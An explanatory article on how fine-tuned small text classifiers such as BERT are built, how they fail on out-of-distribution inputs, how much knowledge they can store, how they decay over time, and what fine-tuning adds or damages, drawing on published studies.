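# Out-of-distribution failure and knowledge limits of fine-tuned small classifiers

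## What is a fine-tuned small classifier, and when is an input outside its distribution?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are the programs that route customers' messages to the right department or screen what people type into a chatbot. Since the late 2010s, developers have mostly built them by fine-tuning a base model, a neural network that has already learned the regularities of language from a large body of text. Fine-tuning means training the model further on labelled examples of one task. A small classifier has between some tens of millions and a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with the large language models behind today's chatbots.

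These classifiers often score above 90% on test texts from the same source as their training examples. They can do much worse on texts from other sources, and their output may give no sign of this.

### How the classifier is built

Suppose a bank wants to sort incoming messages under three labels: *lost card*, *balance* and *transfer*. It has a few thousand old messages that its staff labelled by hand. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva et al., 2020) introduced one real dataset of this kind, BANKING77, which has 13,083 customer queries under 77 labels, some of which partly overlap.

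The bank's base model might be BERT, an encoder, which is a language model that turns a whole text into vectors (lists of numbers) and doesn't generate text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. For the main training task, they selected 15% of the word pieces, hid most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. This requires no human labeling because the answers are already in the text. The smaller version has 110 million parameters and the larger has 340 million.

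When a message comes in, BERT cuts it into word pieces, puts a special marker in front, and computes a vector for every piece. The vector at the front marker, $h$, serves as the summary of the whole message; in the smaller version it has 768 numbers. On top of the encoder the bank places a classification head, which is a table of weights $W$ with one row per label. Multiplying $W$ by $h$ gives one raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which developers read as probabilities. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) writes the whole head as $\text{softmax}(Wh)$. Spelled out for $K$ labels:

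$$z = Wh, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for *lost card*, *balance* and *transfer* are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

At first the weights in $W$ are arbitrary, so the classifier's answers are too. For each labelled message, fine-tuning computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With the logits above, the loss is 0.07 if the correct label is *lost card* and 4.07 if it is *transfer*. Fine-tuning then adjusts every parameter, in BERT as well as in $W$, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *PLEX* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers' decisions, describes the same method seven years later.

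A head for three labels adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 new parameters to a network of 110 million, so nearly every parameter in the finished classifier starts from a value set in pretraining. Devlin and colleagues note that the summary vector still needs fine-tuning before it is of much use, but starting from pretrained values means that fine-tuning takes little compute. They report that any result in their paper can be reproduced from the pretrained model in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a specialised processor that Google rents out.

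### Sizes, and why anyone still uses them

Some of the smallest models in current use are guard models, classifiers that label a language model's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes two of them, with 22 million and 86 million parameters in their main network. Both label a prompt "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override a language model's existing instructions, and "benign" otherwise. Meta built each from a Microsoft encoder, and only the larger model's encoder is multilingual. On an A100 graphics processor, the 22-million-parameter model takes 19 milliseconds to process a 512-token text, and the 86-million-parameter model takes 92 milliseconds. Meta's *Prompt Guard* guidance says developers who have limited resources and only need to check English text will likely prefer the smaller model.

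The largest of these classifiers are guard models with several billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. They are built from generative language models and output their verdict as a word. Decision models are a more recent, related type that takes a question and a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer.

A bank could instead ask a large language model to sort its messages, but the most obvious reason not to is price. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English datasets, using January 2026 prices. Sorting a million news items by topic cost $6 to $10 with the encoders and $276 to $1,272 with the large models. The encoders were also more accurate on this task, at 94 to 95% against 88 to 91%. On film reviews,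 the best large model was more accurate, at 96.5% against 94.8% for the best encoder.

The case for speed is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The encoders ran on two ordinary virtual processors and had median response times of roughly 100 to 150 milliseconds on short texts, several times faster than most of the alternatives. But on the long film reviews, GPT-4o was faster than two of the three encoders. Privacy may matter more to a bank than speed. A bank can run an encoder on its own machines, so customers' messages stay inside the bank, and it can keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

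The accuracy figures come from nearly ideal conditions, because the encoders in this comparison had between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled training texts from the same source as the test texts.

### Ways in which the inputs can change

Write $x$ for a message and $y$ for its correct label. The bank's labelled messages come from a distribution $p(x,y)$, in which some messages and labels are more common than others. A new message is in-distribution if it comes from the same source by the same process, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if the source or process differs. Statisticians classify these differences by which part of the distribution changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the usual definitions.

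Under **covariate shift**, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose the bank opens a chat window in its app, and customers who used to write "I wish to report the loss of my debit card" now type "card gone help". Staff would still give each message the same label as before. Dialect has a similar effect. *dzFinNlp at AraFinNLP* (2024) describes a version of BANKING77 in Modern Standard and Palestinian Arabic, and a test set that also contains Gulf, Levantine and North African Arabic.

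Under **label shift**, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example, since a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. At the bank, a wave of thefts might raise the share of lost-card messages from 10% to 40%. If a vague message such as "problem with my card" is twice as common among lost-card messages as among the rest, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it belongs under *lost card* rises from 18% to 57%. A classifier that learned the old proportions will still answer as if the chance were 18%.

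Under **concept shift**, $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. Until January, the bank sent "Has my salary arrived?" to the transfer team; since then it has wanted such messages under *balance*. Customers still write exactly what they wrote before, so the change cannot be detected from incoming messages alone. In the textbook's extreme case, all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", while the pictures stay the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, uses "label shift" for what the textbook calls concept shift.

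If a customer asks for a mortgage, none of the three labels is right. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call such a query out-of-scope. The mortgage question and "card gone help" both count as OOD, but they pose different problems. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish them by dividing a text's features into two groups. Semantic features are tied to the label, such as the words "lost", "stolen" or "gone" at the bank. Background features, such as length, spelling or politeness, are independent of the label. A background shift is a change in style or domain, while a semantic shift introduces classes that the training data did not contain.

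When a familiar question comes in new wording, one of the labels is still correct and the classifier may well choose it, but new wording alone is a poor guide to whether it will fail. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder to tell positive from negative film reviews, and it scored 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. Another classifier, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% to 77.9% when the sentence pairs came from a different collection with other genres.

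None of the three labels fits the mortgage question. The softmax still gives *lost card*, *balance* and *transfer* probabilities that sum to one, and often one label gets most of the total. The bank could add a fourth label for everything else. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the detection problem this way, with an extra class $K+1$ that may cover many unseen categories. But the bank's examples for that label can only sample what customers might ask, and a new request may resemble none of them.

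### Two training distributions

So far "the distribution" has meant the distribution of the bank's labelled messages. But the base model was pretrained on other text, which has its own distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* therefore distinguishes three distributions (pretraining, fine-tuning and test), where older accounts have two. A message can be inside or outside each of the two training distributions, which gives four cases. The examples assume that the bank fine-tuned the original English BERT and that "Zebi" is a name the bank invented for a new transfer service.

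| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning messages | Example | What the classifier has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Inside | "I lost my card yesterday" | Knowledge of English and many similar labelled messages |
| Inside | Outside | "Can I get a mortgage?" | Knowledge of the words, but no label that fits them |
| Outside | Inside | "My Zebi is stuck", when many labelled messages mention Zebi | Only what the labelled messages taught about Zebi |
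| Outside | Outside | A message in Wolof, a language of Senegal | Stray names and numbers at best |

"Card gone help" would also belong in the table's second row if the labelled messages contain nothing in that style. The classifier is more likely to handle it correctly than the mortgage question, because all three words appear many times in BERT's pretraining text and one of the labels fits.

The third row is easy to overlook because the bank's own tests may look fine. Labelled messages about Zebi teach the classifier to associate the name with *transfer*. They don't give it the broad exposure it has had to words like "card" or "money", so it may misclassify a question that depends on something else about Zebi. The same can happen with a whole language. *WolBanking77* (2025) supplies labelled banking messages in Wolof. If a bank fine-tuned the original BERT on them, Wolof would be inside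 the fine-tuning distribution but outside the English books and encyclopedia text used for pretraining, and the labelled messages would have to teach the language as well as the task.

Which distributions a message is outside depends on the base model as well as the message. For an English BERT fine-tuned on English examples, a Japanese query is outside both the pretraining and fine-tuning distributions. For Multilingual BERT, which was pretrained on many languages, the same query is outside only the fine-tuning distribution, and this can make a large difference. The 2022 review cites an experiment in which Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned only on English labels, performed the task well in languages with other scripts, though it had systematic weaknesses in transferring between languages with different word orders, such as English and Japanese.

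The distinction also helps a developer choose a remedy. If customers keep asking about mortgages, the bank can add a label and some examples. A modest number will probably be enough, because the base model's training text probably covered mortgages well. If customers write in Wolof, a modest number probably won't be enough, and a different base model may be the better choice. In practice the distinction is not sharp, because a kind of text is usually more or less rare in a training set rather than simply present or absent. It is also hard to check, because developers often do not publish what a base model was trained on. The review uses the category "assumed shift" for experiments whose designers assume that training and test data differ without checking, sometimes because they had no access to the training data.

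### Recall, false positive rate and AUROC

A missed report of a stolen card can cost the bank money, so it decides to flag every message to which the classifier gives a *lost card* probability above 0.5. Here are invented counts for 1,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Anything else | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of lost-card messages that the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of all other messages that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Even at that rate, a third of the 135 flags are false alarms, and that fraction would be higher if lost-card messages were rarer.

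Both figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 catches more lost-card messages but raises more false alarms. AUROC, also called AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive (here a lost-card message) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. If two lost-card messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other messages score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the lost-card message has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

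A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be unusable in practice. On a private benchmark, Meta measured an AUROC of 0.987 for the first version of Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the 86-million-parameter version of its successor. At the threshold where 1% of harmless prompts were flagged, the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and its successor 97.5%. The AUROC figures are much closer because AUROC is the share of all pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt in which the attack scores higher. If slightly more than 1% of the harmless prompts outscore four-fifths of the attacks, fewer than one pair in a hundred is misordered, but the classifier misses most attacks at any threshold strict enough for daily use.

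Results on the same benchmark show some effect of the pretraining distribution. The 86-million-parameter model scored 0.998 on English prompts and 0.995 on multilingual prompts, while the 22-million-parameter model dropped from 0.995 to 0.942. Meta attributes the larger drop to the smaller model's base model, which has no version with multilingual pretraining. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop is due to pretraining.

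## How much can a small classifier know, and how far can it reason?

A fine-tuned classifier's parameters have to hold every fact it uses. Experiments suggest that language models can store about 2 bits of fact per parameter. At that rate, a model with 86 million parameters, the size of Meta's larger Prompt Guard, could store about 172 million bits, or 21.5 megabytes. The number of layers also limits how many steps of computation the classifier can make between reading a text and labeling it.

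### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented people because it is hard to count the bits of fact in Wikipedia. A program gave each person a name, picked a pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, and wrote these details up as a short English biography. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-type language models from scratch on only these biographies.

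Random values make the information easy to count, because a model cannot work them out from anything else and has to store them. With 300 possible universities, knowing which one a person attended is worth $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. There were 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, so one biography without its name holds

$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits.}$$

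Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much of this a trained model has stored from the probability it gives to the correct value. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 has stored all 8.2 bits. At a probability of 1/2 it has stored one bit less, and at 1/300 it is only guessing and has stored nothing. They summed the bits over all people, added the bits for the names, and divided by the number of parameters.

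The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered between 10,000 and 10 million people. The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, counting each reworded biography as another exposure. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

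At 2 bits per parameter, 86 million parameters could hold 172 million bits, or about 3.6 million biographies of 47.6 bits each if they held nothing else. Counting the names lowers this to about 3.2 million, and training with only 100 exposures per fact would roughly halve the number. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The 172 million bits are a little over 1% of 14 billion.

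A real base model also has to store grammar, word meanings and a lot of text that nobody will ask about. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect by mixing one part biographies with seven parts useless text. At 100 exposures per fact, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, in front of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

### Why another estimate is higher

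Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can memorize 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the trained model than without it, and counted that saving as memorization. The saving rose with dataset size and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity.

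Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower estimate from the models' probabilities, and separately tested quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Morris and colleagues mention the estimate in a single sentence and mistakenly describe it as coming from quantization. The two estimates more likely differ because the methods count different things. Every token in a random string counts as stored information, but in the biographies only the names and attribute values count. The model also has to use parameters to learn the sentence patterns and the list of universities, and to connect each value to the right person however the sentence is worded, but none of this adds to the estimate.

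The lower figure is a better guide for a classifier, which needs to apply facts to new sentences more than it needs to reproduce memorized strings. The two figures differ by less than a factor of two. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 86-million-parameter model would hold about 310 million bits.

Other uncertainties could matter more. Both groups studied decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, while Prompt Guard and BERT are encoders. In its main training task, BERT predicts only about 15% of the word pieces in a text, so an encoder may need more exposures to a fact to store it. The parameter count is also ambiguous. Allen-Zhu and Li counted all trainable parameters, whereas Meta's figure of 86 million covers only the main network and excludes the table that holds a vector for each word piece. A multilingual table of 250,000 pieces with 768 numbers each would add 192 million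 parameters, and it is unclear whether such a table stores facts at the same rate.

Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware may remove some of its stored knowledge. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on capacity, but cutting it to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 172 million bits would fall to about 60 million.

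### Which facts are missing

A small model tends to lack facts that appear rarely in its training text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest asked for facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. Across 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

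Some of this relation is built into the test. Li sorted the questions by which of six models of increasing size could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a weaker model had succeeded where a stronger one failed. A model with half a billion parameters could answer the questions in the easiest tier but none in the other six. Larger models will do better on a benchmark built this way, so the exact slope deserves less weight than the direction.

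Li's result on progress over time is more informative for someone choosing a base model. On many reasoning benchmarks, newer small models match much larger old ones, and by one published estimate, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If rare facts followed the same pattern, accuracy on Li's questions would have risen by about 15 points a year at a fixed model size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li's explanation is that better training can make a skill more compact, but a fact such as the year a club was founded has to be stored outright. A newer base model may therefore process a sentence much better than an old one of the same size without storing many more obscure names.

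The smallest models in the study are about as large as BERT, but they all generate text, so the result applies to encoders only by analogy.

### How a missing fact becomes a wrong label

"Gammon" is a kind of ham, but in British politics it has also become an insult. Suppose a website has a moderation classifier with two labels, *abusive* and *acceptable*, and both its base model and its labelled examples predate the insult. A user writes "only a gammon would vote for that". The word appeared in recipes in the encoder's training data, and nothing else in the sentence is rude. The vector that reaches the classification head may therefore resemble the vector for a harmless remark, and the head might give *acceptable* a logit of 3 and *abusive* a logit of 0. The softmax would convert these logits to a 95% probability for *acceptable*.

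This calculation has no step that detects when the word has a meaning the classifier never learned. Nor does it detect when a word is entirely new, such as the street name of a new drug. The encoder splits the new word into pieces it has seen in other words, then builds a vector from those pieces and the rest of the sentence. If the message reads "five grams, cash only, meet behind the station", the surrounding words may be enough to produce the right label. But if the new name is the only clue, the label depends on which old words its pieces resemble.

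*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how often new vocabulary changes a hate-speech detector's label. It paired each of 341 sentences with a copy that kept the meaning but replaced an older word with one coined or given a new meaning in recent years. Both sentences should get the same label, but six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of the pairs, and the worst did so in 16%.

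All six were generative models that the researchers prompted for an answer. Four fine-tuned classifiers built on RoBERTa, an encoder closely related to BERT, changed their label in 3.5% to 6.5% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Small classifiers are therefore not always the most sensitive to new words. But a low rate of changed labels is weak evidence of understanding, because a classifier that labels almost everything harmless will also have a low rate. Some of the models with a rate of zero had given every sentence the same label.

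### Decay over time

Language keeps changing after training ends, so gaps of this kind accumulate. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) trained classifiers to moderate online comments from one period and tested them on comments from earlier and later periods. On later comments, their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell by up to 0.31. On earlier comments it fell little or not at all. Distance in time can't be the whole cause, because it should produce similar losses in both directions. The asymmetry fits a simpler explanation, which is that news stories add new words and the old ones stay in use. Much of the new vocabulary came from the COVID-19 pandemic, and classifiers trained before it lost significant accuracy.

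Classifiers can decay because of concept shift as well as missing words. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier for Stack Exchange questions whose AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. Unfamiliar words alone would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it, so concept shift probably contributed too. Retraining every quarter on all the data so far kept performance much more stable.

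The speed of decay depends heavily on the kind of text. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, compared three datasets that span 6 to 19 years and found a smaller drop on book reviews than on social media, where language changes faster. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) also found that the rate of decay differed widely among eight tasks from four domains. Choosing a larger model within the small-model range does not prevent decay. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned T5 language models of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and found that all of them got steadily worse with each year between training and test data.

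A more recent comparison found much smaller losses on one task. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained classifiers to sort scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories. For each cutoff year, they trained on all papers up to that year and tested on all later ones. Most models lost about 3 points of AUROC on the later papers, but two of the pretrained encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points.

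A deployed classifier's losses would probably be larger than these. Holzinger and Colletti trained only small networks on top of fixed pretrained encoders. An encoder released in 2019 had already been trained on text from the 2010s, even when the classifier on top of it had labels only up to 2005. The test papers were therefore outside the period of the labelled examples but often inside the period of the pretraining text. A classifier in use for several years has to classify text that is later than both.

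The studies appear to disagree about whether a developer should choose the classifier that scores best at the time of training. Alkhalifa and colleagues advise doing so because the initial best classifier tended to remain the best in their experiments. Holzinger and Colletti warn that the most accurate models often decay fastest. In predicting star ratings for Amazon reviews, the models that fitted the training years most closely did decline the most, but their average error on later reviews was still lower, at about 0.82, than the roughly 0.84 of the steadiest model trained without a pretrained encoder's own summary of the text. They lost this advantage only in the most distant years, so the averages support Alkhalifa and colleagues' advice more than the warning suggests.

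### One pass through a fixed number of layers

Choosing some labels requires combining several facts in order. BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process all the words of a text in parallel within each layer and then pass the result to the next. The smaller BERT has 12 layers, so every message gets 12 rounds of processing, whether it reads "I lost my card" or describes a complicated dispute about who authorised which payment.

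William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that reads a text and answers at once, using numbers of limited precision, can do no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit. This is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The circuit may have more gates per layer for a longer text, but the number of layers stays fixed.

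Most computer scientists believe that circuits like these cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. The hard problems are those where each step needs the result of the previous one, such as following a chain of rules of unlimited length. Nobody has proved this, so the limit on transformers is conditional. The limit also applies to texts that grow without bound, so it doesn't settle what 12 layers can do with a short message.

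A model can compute more by writing out its reasoning, because each new word takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can read everything written so far. The model can therefore write down an intermediate result and continue from it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how much the model writes. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can keep track of a situation that changes from word to word, such as whether a door is open after a long list of openings and closings. If the number of steps can grow as fast as any fixed power of the length, then under some assumptions about the architecture, such models can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can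 solve efficiently.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. Training may not find that setting, and an experiment with BERT shows how much what a model learns can differ from what it could compute.

### A logic task that BERT can solve but does not learn

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a set of logic puzzles. Here is one in the same style. Alice is kind and tired. If she is kind, she is calm. If she is calm and tired, she is quiet. Is Alice quiet? The answer is yes and takes two steps, from kind to calm, then from calm and tired to quiet. The paper's puzzles used 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules, and 0 to 6 steps. The adjectives carried no meaning, so solving a puzzle required no knowledge of the world.

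A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every puzzle. It goes through the rules, adds whatever follows from the facts so far, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with $n$ layers can do this for puzzles of up to $n-2$ steps. In their construction, the first layer processes the text and later layers each perform one round of forward chaining. When they set the parameters of a 12-layer BERT by hand, it solved every puzzle of up to 10 steps using only a small part of its parameters, so the task is well within the limits of a single pass.

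They then fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained BERT on example puzzles, as a developer would, and generated the puzzles in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out the answers. The labels-first method decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks rules consistent with those choices. Both methods can produce any puzzle in the small world, but they produce some puzzles more often than others. Each training collection came from a set of 560,000 puzzles, with 80,000 for each number of steps.

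The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of steps a puzzle needs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
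| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

BERT was almost perfect on new puzzles from the same source as its training examples, but its accuracy could fall close to chance on puzzles from the other source. When trained on labels-first puzzles, it failed even on puzzles from the other source that need only one step of reasoning. Training on both sources did not solve the problem. A slight change to the labels-first method, which created more ways to prove the same answer, lowered accuracy on six-step puzzles to 55.2%. The rules of logic were the same in every test, so a model that had learned forward chaining would have passed them all.

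BERT had learned to rely at least partly on the number of rules in a puzzle. The more rules a puzzle has, the more likely it is that some chain of them leads to a yes. The answer was yes for about half of the rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. To test whether BERT relied on this, Zhang and colleagues assembled a balanced training set, in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. On six-step puzzles, the accuracy of the BERT trained on the original rules-first set dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% when the puzzles came from the balanced set. A BERT trained on the balanced set did better on the labels-first puzzles, scoring 68.1% at six steps against the original's 57.3%.

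Removing one such pattern therefore helped, but 68.1% is still poor, and removing several at once soon requires generating too many puzzles. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also predict the answer. For one combination of values, balancing the number of facts required generating at least 5.5 times as many puzzles as the final training set would contain. Adding the average length of the rules raised this to 20 times, and adding the number of rules raised it to almost 56 times. There may be many more unidentified patterns. These puzzles are an unusually clear example of shortcut learning, which a later section covers more generally, because the correct procedure exists, the network can represent it, and it explains every training example.

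The result is a limited guide to everyday classifiers. Much text classification needs no chain of inferences, and the BERT trained on rules-first puzzles kept 96% accuracy on puzzles from the other source that needed at most three steps. Zhang and colleagues also trained only on final answers and did not test whether examples with the intermediate steps written out would have taught the procedure. But developers usually have only final labels. A content policy might ban instructions for making weapons, allow them in fiction, and ban them again if the fiction contains a working recipe. Training on labelled examples of that policy rewards any pattern that predicts the verdicts, including patterns that have little to do with the policy.

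### Classifiers that write out their reasoning

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a developer's written policy as input along with the text to classify. Each model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, and the developer can read both. A conventional safety classifier isn't given the policy and learns it indirectly from thousands of texts that people labelled by applying it. Its developers have to label new examples and retrain it to change the policy, while developers using gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the policy's text.

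This can also help with missing facts. If the policy explains that "gammon" is now an insult, the model can use the explanation even if the new meaning isn't stored in its parameters. But the developer has to know about the new meaning first. Reasoning alone is a poor substitute for a fact that is in neither the policy nor the parameters. In 30 comparisons of a model's ordinary and reasoning modes, Li found that reasoning improved scores on factual questions by an average of 2.3 points, with no gain on the most obscure ones.

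OpenAI's results make it hard to judge how much the written reasoning itself contributes. The two models have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, so even the smaller is more than 200 times the size of an 86-million-parameter encoder and can store far more facts. On a test that required the right verdict under several policies at once, both did better than GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, they did slightly worse. The models OpenAI names for comparison are also reasoning models, so these tests do not show how a small trained classifier would have done on the same texts.

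OpenAI does address that comparison in its list of limitations. It has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still classify content better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. OpenAI gives no figures and does not say whether the test content came from the same source as the labelled examples. If it did, the advantage is like the one Zhang and colleagues' BERT had on puzzles from its own source, and it might disappear on content from a different source.

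Reasoning models are also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives, because they have to generate an explanation before giving a verdict. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it still runs small, fast classifiers first, and its internal reasoning model reviews only the content they flag.

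## What does fine-tuning add to the base model, and what does it damage?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled messages changes nearly every parameter in the base model, but it seems to add few facts. A common view is that a language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge for the task. Experiments on question answering broadly support this view, but they also show that a model that learns new facts in fine-tuning starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In experiments on image classifiers, fine-tuning raised accuracy on familiar inputs but lowered it on unfamiliar ones.

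### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first had to find out which facts a model already knew. They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model, on short factual questions with answers from the database Wikidata. They asked each question ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next word, and 16 more answers drawn at random from its probabilities. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

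| Category | How the model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with all ten sets | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some sets | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some random answers right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No right answer at all | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

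They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. None of the test questions appeared in fine-tuning, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown facts out of training would have made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model gave the right answer to every training question, including the unknown ones, but it had become worse at the test questions. A simple formula describes the test accuracy in percent quite well:

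$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that never appeared in training, so learning where an obscure town is can make the model answer wrongly about who founded a company.

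The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. In that case, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% at the 50th pass. For a model trained only on "maybe known" facts, accuracy on the same questions fell from 98.4% to 97.5%.

That second model also had the best overall accuracy, ahead of one trained only on highly known facts. The difference came mainly from the "maybe known" test questions, where the second model scored 69.9% and the other scored 60.1%. Fine-tuning therefore made the model better at retrieving facts it had only sometimes retrieved before, as well as teaching it the format of an answer.

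Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered to 61.8%, and longer training no longer lowered it. But the model answered at most 58.7% of the test questions. Multiplying the two figures gives about 36% of all questions answered correctly, compared with a peak of 43% for ordinary fine-tuning, so the model withheld some right answers as well as many wrong ones.

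### How new facts damage old ones

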